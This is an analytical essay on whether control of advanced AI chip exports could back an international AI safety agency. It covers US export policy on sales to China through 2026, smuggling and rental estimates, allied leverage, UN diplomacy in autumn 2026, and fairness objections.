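The administration promised a replacement but took 18 months to produce one. Belfield had expected controls to tighten "no matter what", but they loosened in 2025. The protests also suggest that a licensing system covering friendly countries is much harder to sustain than one aimed at China.

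### H200 sales to China

President Trump went further in December 2025, after meeting President Xi Jinping, and said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Until then BIS had started from a presumption of denial, meaning that it would normally refuse a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review from 15 January 2026, on several conditions:

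- Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exporter had to certify that the sale would not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- The buyer had to screen its users, and the application had to list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.
- An independent American laboratory had to confirm the chips' performance, though it could test a sample.

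The chips also had to pass through the United States, where the government charged a 25% tariff.

Governments can evidently attach detailed conditions to chip sales, but none of these conditions concerned the safety of the models buyers would train. Officials would also have had trouble checking compliance inside China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) points out that a buyer can move chips after import or hide the real user behind a shell company.

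The policy could have supplied a lot of compute. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that it allowed Chinese customers to buy just under a million H200s. At the chip speed in the earlier examples, a million chips could reach Belfield's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about three days. The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy.

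Most of these chips never reached their buyers, because Beijing restricted imports to encourage companies to use Chinese processors. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Reuters reporting in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. A company with 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or about 29 days to perform 10<sup>25</sup>.

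Nvidia said on 17 November 2026 that it had stopped shipping these chips to China and gave no reason. In the quarter ending 25 October, it had sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. That would be about 60,000 chips at $40,000 each.

Beijing therefore limited the trade at least as effectively as Washington did. This is a problem for any plan to use chips as a reward, because a government that is already turning chips away has little reason to fear losing them.

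### The position in December 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could rent them in other countries. Partly for this reason, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026).

An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. It requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere that gives companies from China, or from other countries under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their top speed, 750 of these chips would take more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and about 13 months to perform 10<sup>25</sup>.

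The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. A customer renting 700 chips in each of ten data centres would have 7,000, enough for 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about six weeks if exchanging data caused no delay. To apply the limit, officials would have to show that the ten data centres were linked.

The rule can also cover chips already in a data centre if the owner starts renting them to a restricted customer. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to an American company that meets reporting requirements. BIS also formally repealed most of the diffusion rule.

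The new rule may not last either. BIS had advised that export law did not cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill to change this, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. A later administration could withdraw the rule, as this one withdrew the diffusion rule.

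A law would be harder to reverse, and Congress had several bills under way.

| Bill | Main provision | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | A tracking or inventory system for advanced AI chips sent abroad | Cleared for the final defence bill in December 2026 |
| AI Overwatch Act | No sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months; limits on remote access | Cleared for the final defence bill in December 2026 |
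| Match Act | Stricter limits on chipmaking equipment, including equipment from allied countries | Cleared for the final defence bill in December 2026 |
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | Rewards for whistleblowers of 10% to 30% of the fines collected | The Senate passed it in May 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Export controls on cloud computing | The House had passed it by February 2026 |

None of the first three was law yet in early December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill. That gave them a good chance of becoming law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

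They also had support from both parties. In January a House committee approved a version of the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), although the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, opposed it. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the administration was helping to draft the bills but had not endorsed them. Pressure grew that month when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned for 11 days in a scandal involving the head of a company under investigation for export violations.

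By the end of 2026, Belfield's prediction of stricter controls looked much more likely to be correct than it had a year earlier. But the government had changed its policy so often that it could easily do so again before an agency existed.

#### Allied controls on chipmaking equipment

China needs foreign chipmaking equipment to expand its production of advanced chips, so exporting countries' control over this equipment may matter more in the long run than their control over finished chips. The Netherlands and Japan have joined the United States in restricting equipment sales, but their companies still sell a lot to China. ASML, the Dutch lithography company, expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from there.

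Sponsors of the Match Act want to reduce that trade. The version they introduced in April 2026 covered advanced etching tools and deep ultraviolet lithography, which is older than extreme ultraviolet lithography. Supporters argued that Chinese companies were buying equipment for older factories and later moving it to more advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). Allies would have had 150 days to adopt similar restrictions. After that, the United States could have applied its own rules to their companies, because many foreign machines use American technology.

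Lawmakers later softened the bill. Under the new version, American officials would first negotiate with allies, and equipment makers could keep servicing restricted machines in China if they had American permission. These complex machines need regular maintenance, so a total ban on servicing could have reduced production at existing factories as well as future growth.

Belfield's treaty needs the Netherlands and Japan as willing members, which is more likely if the United States negotiates with them first. If it instead forced them to give up Chinese customers, they would have more reason to remove American parts from their machines and less reason to sign an agreement that gave Washington more influence over their exports.

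### How many chips China has and can make

China can get computing power by buying chips, smuggling them, renting them abroad or making its own. The available figures for these routes use different units and vary greatly in reliability.

| Route | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed purchases | $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026 | Nvidia's reported sales |
| Smuggling through one company, Megaspeed | About $12 billion between March 2024 and June 2025 | A press allegation; Megaspeed says it complied with the law |
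| Smuggling networks | At least eight, each with deals above $100 million | A US senator's office, citing unnamed reports |
| Rental abroad | $44 billion to $62 billion of Nvidia's revenue at risk next year | A bank's forecast of the new rule's effect |
| Chinese production | Fewer than about 500,000 chips comparable to the H200 in 2026 | Derived from an estimate by unnamed researchers |

#### Smuggling

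*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* gives the figure of eight networks. Eight deals of $100 million would buy about 20,000 chips at $40,000 each, but this is a minimum, and the Megaspeed allegation alone involves fifteen times as much money. American prosecutors have described other schemes, including one in November 2025 that allegedly sent chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. A prosecution can provide good evidence about one scheme, but little about how many others went undetected.

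Researchers have found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models which suggest that the models were trained on Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Anyone can apply this method without entering a data centre, but it does not show how many chips the developers used, or whether they smuggled the chips into China or rented them elsewhere.

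Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments considered diversion "relatively small and insignificant". If the Megaspeed allegation is true, that view was too optimistic. $12 billion could buy 300,000 chips, more than half of the upper estimate for China's production in 2026.

#### Rental

*Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies forecast a $44 billion effect on Nvidia's revenue. At $40,000 per chip, that would be 1.1 million chips, though newer chips may cost more and the forecast estimates revenue, not the number of chips rented to Chinese companies. Nvidia expects no effect on its total revenue because other customers are waiting for the same chips.

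Even if the forecast is several times too high, rental could give Chinese companies far more compute than the licensed purchases did. A policy that only counted chips inside China would miss most of that compute.

#### Production in China

Tang and Tran report that a million H200s would be more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026, which implies an estimate below about 500,000. They do not name the researchers who made the estimate or explain how they made it. An estimate based on factory capacity, for instance, could be badly wrong if many of the chips were faulty or the factories ran short of high-bandwidth memory.

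Counting chips also hides differences in quality. Tang and Tran judge that the H200 has better software than Huawei's Ascend chips, works better in large clusters, and does more computing per watt. The gap narrows when engineers adapt the whole system to the Chinese chip. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

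China therefore seems to be well behind in 2026, in both quantity and quality. But it is hard to tell from the evidence how quickly it is catching up, which matters more for an agency that may not exist until the 2030s. Belfield thought a self-sufficient Chinese supply was "years if not decades away", and whether it takes years or decades makes a big difference to his plan.

### Would sales or denial use up the leverage faster?

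Exporters' leverage over a state is the difference between what the state can do with their chips and what it could do without them. Selling chips and refusing to sell them can both reduce this difference.

Opponents of sales argue that the exporter loses control of each chip on delivery, and that the buyer, now less short of compute, has less need to accept conditions later. Brian Mast, the Republican who sponsored the AI Overwatch Act in the House, compares advanced AI chips to military equipment and wants similar controls on them. Tang and Tran expect H200 sales to help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term while China continues building its own industry. They think the imported chips may be a "temporary bridge" until domestic production grows.

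Supporters of sales think that withholding American chips helps Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers who would prefer an American product. Those customers fund the chipmakers' research, and their engineers write software for the Chinese chips and find faults in them. A company that has adapted its work to Huawei chips has less reason to return to Nvidia. Huang, whose company would profit from the sales, said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

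Beijing's response to the H200 is the best evidence so far, and it counts against Huang's argument. Selling American chips cannot prevent buyers from switching to domestic chips if their government is determined to promote the switch. The American chips were legally available, but the Chinese government kept most of them out to protect demand for domestic ones. In some cases it reportedly let companies import foreign chips only if they also bought Chinese chips under a 70:30 ratio. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping.

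Yet this tested only one offer. The United States offered an older chip, with a tariff and close monitoring, after three years of restrictions that had given Beijing good reason to distrust American suppliers. Beijing might have accepted newer chips, or might have been less determined to replace American chips if the restrictions had never begun. Chinese companies also wanted more foreign compute than their government allowed. Tencent's president said the American rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China".

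Refusing to sell chips to China increases demand for Chinese ones, but refusing to sell chipmaking equipment makes it harder for Chinese factories to meet that demand. A government could therefore keep Chinese companies dependent on foreign chips by selling them chips but not the equipment to make their own. Some risk would remain, because withholding equipment would also bring customers to Chinese equipment makers.

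### How long the leverage might last

Suppose there is a constant yearly chance *p* that a rival supply of chips becomes good enough and large enough to end the exporters' leverage. The probability that the leverage survives *n* years is:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 5%, the leverage has a 60% chance of surviving ten years. If *p* is 8%, the chance is 43%. Nobody can detect so small a difference in the current evidence, but it determines whether the leverage is more likely to survive the ten years than to be lost.

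Now suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance stays at 5% if the exporters sell chips and rises to 8% if they refuse, but that selling also gives away some of their leverage immediately. How much leverage could they give away and still be better off selling?

| Years until the agency exists | Leverage survives if the exporters sell (5%) | Leverage survives if they refuse (8%) | Most they could give away and still gain by selling |
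|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 66% | 15% |
| 10 | 60% | 43% | 27% |
| 20 | 36% | 19% | 47% |

Refusing sales is more attractive if an agency will exist soon, because the exporters keep all their leverage and a rival has little time to develop. A longer wait favours selling, provided that sales slow substitution. If refusing sales had no effect on substitution, as Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests, selling would only give leverage away.

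The chance of losing this leverage probably changes over time. Ansari roughly estimates that the countries now controlling chip production could lose the power to require built-in controls between 2032 and 2036, which implies that the risk is low for several years and then rises steeply. An agency that existed by 2030 might then have most of today's leverage, while one founded in 2036 might have almost none, however tightly exporters had restricted sales.

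Leverage over other countries may outlast leverage over China. A Gulf state can turn to Chinese chips only if China makes enough to export, and in 2026 China could not meet its own demand. But a few large shipments could give an important country an alternative, so China might export some chips for political reasons before it had enough at home.

#### What would have to be measured

To estimate the yearly chance, analysts would need several kinds of data:

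- how many working AI chips Chinese factories make each year, and how much high-bandwidth memory they have for them
- how well thousands of these chips perform together in a long training run
- how much compute Chinese companies buy, smuggle, rent and make, in a common unit such as H100 equivalents
- how many Chinese chips go to other countries
- how much American restrictions increase the demand for Chinese chips

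The effect of export restrictions on demand for Chinese chips is the hardest to measure, because Beijing was already promoting its own industry. Researchers could compare Chinese companies that received H200s with similar ones that didn't, and see whether the first group ordered fewer domestic chips. But the comparison would be unreliable if Beijing's ratio had required companies to buy Chinese chips in order to import H200s.

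### Could an agency reuse the tools?

Enforcing export controls and running an agency both require knowing where chips are. The Chip Security Act would require a location tracking or inventory system for advanced AI chips sent abroad, which is close to Belfield's first phase. The bill would also require manufacturers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

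Under the November rule, BIS also expects exporters to keep records of the checks that a foreign data centre makes on its customers, including who owns them (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). An agency could use similar records to find customers with enough compute for a large training run.

But the American system is designed to identify Chinese customers, while an agency would have to detect dangerous training runs by anyone. Suppose an American company and a Chinese company each rent 50,000 chips in the same Brazilian data centre. The rule limits remote access only for the Chinese company. The agency would need the same information about both, so governments would have to extend the reporting requirements to every large customer. This would require new rules but little new technology.

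Other governments would also need access to the records and confidence in them. The laboratories that test H200 shipments must be American, and the export records go to an American department. If the tracking system has been used for ten years to enforce American restrictions on China, Beijing is unlikely to accept it as neutral merely because an international agency takes it over. Belfield's plan would work better if the exporters designed the registry for shared use from the start.

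There are early signs that buying countries will accept some reporting. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. American concern about diversion through Southeast Asia was growing at the time, so Malaysia's need for chips may have influenced the decision. BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions. This approach resembles Belfield's idea of judging a whole state's compliance, but the United States would judge alone.

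### Would the exporters use the leverage for safety?

So far, the United States has used access to chips mainly to keep compute from China, protect supplies for American customers and raise money. A 25% tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would raise about $600 million in a quarter. To back an agency, the United States would have to put safety standards ahead of these goals, but the Trump administration has repeatedly rejected global regulation of AI.

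Belfield claims only that stronger controls would let a later government agree, not that this one would. But tighter controls can also make a later agreement harder. If Congress bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, a president cannot offer those chips in return for Chinese participation until the ban ends or Congress changes it. In January Sacks endorsed a post complaining that the AI Overwatch Act would restrict the president's freedom to use chip sales strategically. The committee's version of the bill also let Congress block individual export licences.

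The ban's minimum length of 18 months limits this problem, since an agency would take much longer to create. But Congress might renew the ban, and each renewal would strengthen the expectation that China can never regain access. A permanent ban would rule out the renewed access that Belfield's treaty is meant to offer China, leaving Washington with plenty of leverage but no legal way to use it on China.

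### Which measures help under either view?

A government can act before settling the dispute over sales, because some measures would be useful whether refusing to sell chips preserves the leverage or reduces it.

| Measure | If refusing chips preserves leverage | If refusing chips speeds up substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and location checks | Makes restrictions harder to evade | Makes conditional sales easier to supervise |
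| Rewards for whistleblowers | Uncovers smuggling | Uncovers breaches of sales conditions |
| Customer records at data centres | Shows where restricted companies rent chips | Lets exporters allow some rental and limit the rest |
| Restrictions on chipmaking equipment | Delay a rival supply | Still delay it, unless rival equipment makers catch up quickly |
| Ban on chip sales | Keeps the buyer short of compute | Gives the buyer's own chipmakers more customers |
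| Ban on remote access | Keeps the buyer short of compute | Encourages companies to obtain their own chips |

Tang and Tran warn that every additional layer of monitoring, even tracking, gives a country another reason to develop its own chips, which may shorten the period in which controls have any effect. This is an argument for collecting only the information needed for enforcement, such as the country a chip is in instead of its exact position.

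Remote access may deserve different treatment from chip sales, because a cloud company can cut off a customer the same day. If the exporters want to offer China conditional access, renting out chips located outside China would be the safest way to begin. They could require safety tests for large training runs and end access if the customer refused. The customer would still keep any model weights it had already obtained, so the conditions would have to apply before and during training.

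Some experts in a working group that Tang and Tran consulted thought a system with different levels of access was "quite doable" for data centres overseas. Companies could rent older chips fairly freely, with stricter checks and limits on location for the most advanced ones. The November rule leaves room for this because it requires a licence for large-scale access rather than banning it. BIS could make safety tests a condition of some licences and learn whether Chinese companies accepted them, without allowing any more chip sales to China.

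## Which states would join, and who would be bound?

A safety condition on chip sales needs exporters that want to impose it and buyers willing to accept it. Belfield thinks the chip treaty could start with the active support of the main producers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Of these five, only the Netherlands signed an appeal for an international AI body when governments set out their views on the idea at the United Nations in September 2026.

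### The diplomacy of autumn 2026

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September. In the appeal, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, leaders ask companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and tell each other about serious incidents. They also want UN members to consider an institution that could set standards, help with verification and call states together when AI systems reach agreed levels of capability. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

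The Dutch government published the appeal the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission, but the signatures cover only 20 countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The appeal is not binding and sets no technical thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes.

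The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for common standards for testing models, better verification and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for international standards and fast reporting of incidents. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator and wanted each government to build its own expertise and share good practice. A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

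Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that Britain would use the presidency to seek a single set of global safety standards, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it is better suited than the September appeal to winning over the main AI powers. But Taiwan is not a member, and the Netherlands takes part only through the European Union or as a guest.

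The United States and China have also begun to talk directly about AI. Their economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September, and Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI at the White House four days later. The United States then announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue.

On 26 September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. Such a treaty would set out principles and create institutions, as the UN's climate convention does, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to start negotiations, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* The Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on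 responsible AI for 15 December 2026, and the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance is due in May 2027.

The September appeal does not mention chips or compute. In the press accounts of the Security Council session, the Trump–Xi meeting and Singapore's speech, nobody proposes withholding chips from a state that breaks safety standards. Biometric Update calls it an open question whether an international body would have its own enforcement powers. Belfield's proposed agency has many more supporters than it did in 2024, but no government appears to sponsor his chip treaty.

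### What each group would gain and give up

| Group | Main gain | Main cost | Would losing chip imports hurt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Safety rules in other countries, and more help in enforcing export controls | Outside checks on its companies, and less freedom over chip sales | Only if its allies stopped making chips for it |
| Chip-producing allies | A say in decisions that Washington now makes | Lost customers | Yes, since no ally makes every part of a chip |
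| China | A chance to buy better chips | Inspections, and possible delays for its leading companies | Less and less as its own industry grows |
| Gulf states and other large importers | A more predictable supply of chips | Outside checks on their data centres | Yes, severely |
| Countries with little compute | Protection from accidents elsewhere, and perhaps access to models | Fewer open-weight models | Hardly, because they buy few chips |

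The threat of losing chips works best on countries that want many chips but don't make any. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that lacked effective rules on frontier AI in 2024 and might resent a limit on their purchases. Since then, the foreign ministers of the Emirates and Bahrain have signed the September appeal. Saudi Arabia did not sign, though according to Biometric Update, Federico Fusco's research finds that preventive rules on AI are emerging there too.

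Signing an appeal costs a Gulf government very little. To see when it would pay to accept inspections, let *V* be the yearly value of access to new chips and *C* the yearly cost of meeting the standards. Let *p* be the chance that a compliant country gets the chips, and *q* the chance that a non-compliant one gets them anyway. Complying pays if:

(*p* − *q*) × *V* > *C*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that access is worth $10 billion a year and compliance costs $1 billion. If *p* is 90% and *q* is 20%, complying has an expected benefit of $7 billion, well above the cost. If *p* is 60% and *q* is 55%, the expected benefit is only $500 million, which is less than the cost, so the government does better to ignore the agency.

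So the treaty could fail even if every importer badly wanted chips. Exemptions for friendly countries, smuggling and exports of Chinese chips would all raise *q*. Refusing a compliant buyer over an unrelated dispute would lower *p*.

Foreign buyers have a recent reason to doubt that obeying the rules would protect them. In June 2026, an American directive made Anthropic suspend access to its newest models for foreign nationals only. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched off the models for everyone for 18 days, as Biometric Update recounts. The directive concerned models, not chips, but foreign customers who had done nothing wrong still lost access.

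### What would hold the United States to the standards

The treaty would penalize importers that break the rules by cutting off their chip supply, but the United States designs the chips and already has most of them. Gomes cites 2025 Epoch AI data that put about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and about 15% in China. If an American company skipped a required safety test, only other chip-producing countries could apply the penalty.

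Belfield argues that these allies have power over the United States because it needs Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese factories and other foreign resources. If Washington insisted on developing AI alone instead of through the joint project he proposes, its allies could withhold those resources and start a joint project without it. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering proposals to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, which could have been the core of such a project. But he considers a project without the United States very much a second-best option for the allies. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and he doubts that they could replace its protection themselves or that Britain and France would provide it instead.

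The same dependence weakens any threat to enforce the chip treaty. If TSMC stopped making chips for American companies, Nvidia would soon have little to sell. But TSMC would lose its largest customers, Taiwan would put its American military support at risk, and American companies would keep the chips already in their data centres. A Dutch ban on selling lithography machines would work more slowly, because existing factories could keep making chips for some time. Nobody would expect an ally to take such risks over one missed safety test.

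The allies might be more willing to carry out a smaller threat. American export controls on China depend on their cooperation, which they could make conditional on the United States accepting the same safeguards at home. If they stopped cooperating, their companies would gain Chinese customers rather than lose American ones. Washington could respond by applying its own export rules to foreign machines that contain American technology, so the threat would work better during treaty negotiations than as a punishment afterwards.

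Belfield leaves the treaty's voting rule open but discusses how states might run the joint project. He considers consensus, majority voting and voting shares based partly on financial contributions, as at the International Monetary Fund. Any of these could lead to deadlock or let other members outvote the United States, so he expects the American government to make the decisions after informing or consulting its partners, who could object or leave. If the chip treaty worked the same way, the allies could help write the standards but could not enforce them against the United States, which has the most frontier developers.

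Ordinary law may be a better constraint. California already places binding duties on developers of frontier models, and the EU's AI Act applies to American companies that offer their models in Europe. Neither law depends on withholding chips. But a state law is weaker than a treaty obligation that Congress has written into federal law, and EU rules may not cover an American model that its developer uses only internally or for the armed forces.

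Taiwan makes most AI chips but is not a member of the United Nations, so a UN convention would probably leave it out. Belfield's exporters could negotiate their own treaty and include Taiwan, but China would object to any treaty that recognised Taiwan as a state. China and Taiwan are both members of the World Trade Organization, which Taiwan joined as a separate customs territory rather than as a state. A chip treaty could use the same formula, since it also deals with trade.

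### China outside the agency

Belfield sees a clear advantage in including China. If all the main AI powers belonged to the agency, each would have less reason to fear that another was getting ahead by ignoring the safeguards. But he thinks an agency of American allies is more likely because of the general hostility between China and the United States, Chinese anger at the chip controls, and Western fear of Chinese spying.

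He also responds to the objection that the chip treaty would antagonise China further. He argues that the export controls in force when he wrote cut China off from advanced chips, while the treaty would at least let it regain access if others could verify its assurances.

This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his plan. China could not easily qualify if it could not join the agency that certifies countries. He also writes later in the paper that the chip treaty would "continue and deepen" a situation in which China cannot compete at the frontier. The treaty would offer China a real way back only if it let the agency assess non-member countries, or promised membership to any country that met published conditions.

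Belfield's comparison with a complete ban is also out of date, because Washington now allows some H200 sales to China. Compared with that policy, the treaty would add safety conditions to an offer that China has largely refused. The treaty would look more generous if Congress banned sales of better chips, as it was preparing to do in December.

Chinese buyers have accepted conditions before. In 2007 the United States created the Validated End User programme, which Gomes cites as an early form of conditional access. Approved buyers, at first only in China, could receive certain dual-use goods without a separate licence for each shipment if they accepted monitoring and promised to use the goods as agreed. But that programme covered individual companies and sites, while Belfield's treaty would require an assessment of the Chinese government and its whole system of AI regulation.

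#### China's stated position

At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. An international agency could provide all three. But he warned against forming a "petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology and forcing other countries to take sides, according to ABC News. He wanted every country to be free to choose its own AI technology. A chip treaty among American allies would be a clear example of what he opposed.

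Fu also urged countries to promote open-source models, which is China's approach. An agency that required strong protection for the weights of dangerous models might prevent Chinese companies from publishing their best models, so the safeguards could cause a dispute even if nobody withheld chips.

China has also begun to build its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which gives developing countries a forum that does not depend on American approval. If the United States and its allies founded an agency without China, many governments could join China's organisation instead, or join both and follow only the rules they liked.

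The Business Times reports that Balakrishnan told Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, that China believes it suffered more than a century of humiliation because it missed the Industrial Revolution, and does not intend to miss another such opportunity. He said China wants a level playing field and access to technology, but stressed that he was guessing. If he is right, Beijing might welcome chips but would resent having to earn them from a group of its rivals.

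#### Agreements based on reciprocity

The treaty could do little to punish China, which already has trouble buying the best chips and makes less advanced ones itself. The exporters could offer China better access as a reward, but that access would become less valuable as Chinese chips improved.

Belfield briefly suggests a different arrangement for adversaries, modelled on the START treaties, under which the United States and Russia checked each other's nuclear arsenals. The allied project could tell China when it planned a large training run and share edited versions of its risk assessments and test results. Chinese developers could presumably do the same in return. Each government would have a reason to comply as long as it valued what the other disclosed.

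Reciprocity would suit relations between the United States and China better than conditional access, because neither would have to accept the other as its judge. The new incident channel could be a start, since both governments want to know quickly about an accident that might affect them. But reciprocity would not protect against a government that decides a secret training run is worth more than the information it would lose. To detect such a run in time, the two countries would need stronger verification methods, most of which are still years away.

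### The fairness objection

Many countries have hardly any advanced AI chips to lose. Gomes cites a 2024 study that found large public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, and data centres offering GPUs in only 30 of those. China and the United States together had 49 cloud regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world had 52. The study divided countries into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training, a "Compute South" with chips suited mainly to running models, and a "Compute Desert" with neither.

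For countries in the Compute Desert, limits on open-weight models could matter more than limits on chips. A government that cannot train a model can still download a small one, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to local languages. Gomes argues that restricting such models without offering a supervised alternative would make poorer countries more dependent on foreign cloud companies. Such restrictions could also push users towards illegal or unmonitored services.

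These countries may also object to the treaty in principle. Belfield expects critics to say that it, like the NPT, unfairly allows some states to have a dangerous capability while forbidding it to others. The NPT also exempts the five nuclear powers from the inspections that other members must accept.

The chip treaty would be fairer than the NPT in one respect, because under conditional access any country that met the safeguards could buy chips and train frontier models, though few could afford to. The NPT allows no further country to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state. But the nuclear powers did promise to negotiate towards disarmament, while Belfield's treaty would not require the leading AI countries to give up or share their advantage.

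#### Benefit sharing

Supporters of the agency reply that it would share the benefits of AI as well as limit its dangers. Belfield makes the moral argument that people everywhere should receive some of the benefits because they bear some of the risk. He adds that agreements to share benefits often depend on bargaining. Under the Nagoya Protocol, for instance, poorer countries obtain a share of the benefits when others use their genetic resources. He suggests that these countries might bargain similarly over AI, using their contribution to training data or the risk that someone on their territory could misuse AI and harm richer countries.

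Neither seems to give poor countries a strong bargaining position. Companies have already collected much of the data they need, and a poor country cannot easily threaten to allow a disaster that would hurt its own people too. Belfield himself says the question needs more research. Votes may be more useful to these countries, because a UN convention would need the support of many governments. Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that any international arrangement must give every country a meaningful role, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*.

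#### Regional bodies

Gomes would let regional organisations judge who is complying. Authorities under the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the South American trade bloc Mercosur would check chips' reports on their own use. They would also settle disputes and adapt the standards to local law. Smaller countries could share technical staff through joint organisations like those that distribute internet addresses. Development banks and other funds could pay for the first monitored chips, for use in public services such as health and education.

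This would help with two weaknesses in Belfield's plan. A country that was refused chips would have somewhere to take a dispute, and its neighbours would help decide it. But a regional authority might be lenient towards an important member, and exporters would have to decide whether to trust its certificates. If exporters could reject a certificate whenever they liked, they would still be the ones deciding who gets chips.

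Regional bodies would also leave the main inequality in place unless someone inspected the exporters too. The United States faced a similar complaint during the NPT negotiations, when other industrial countries feared that inspections would disadvantage only their nuclear companies. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to admit IAEA inspectors to American nuclear sites, except those with direct national security significance, although the treaty would not require it. A future president could make the same offer for commercial data centres.
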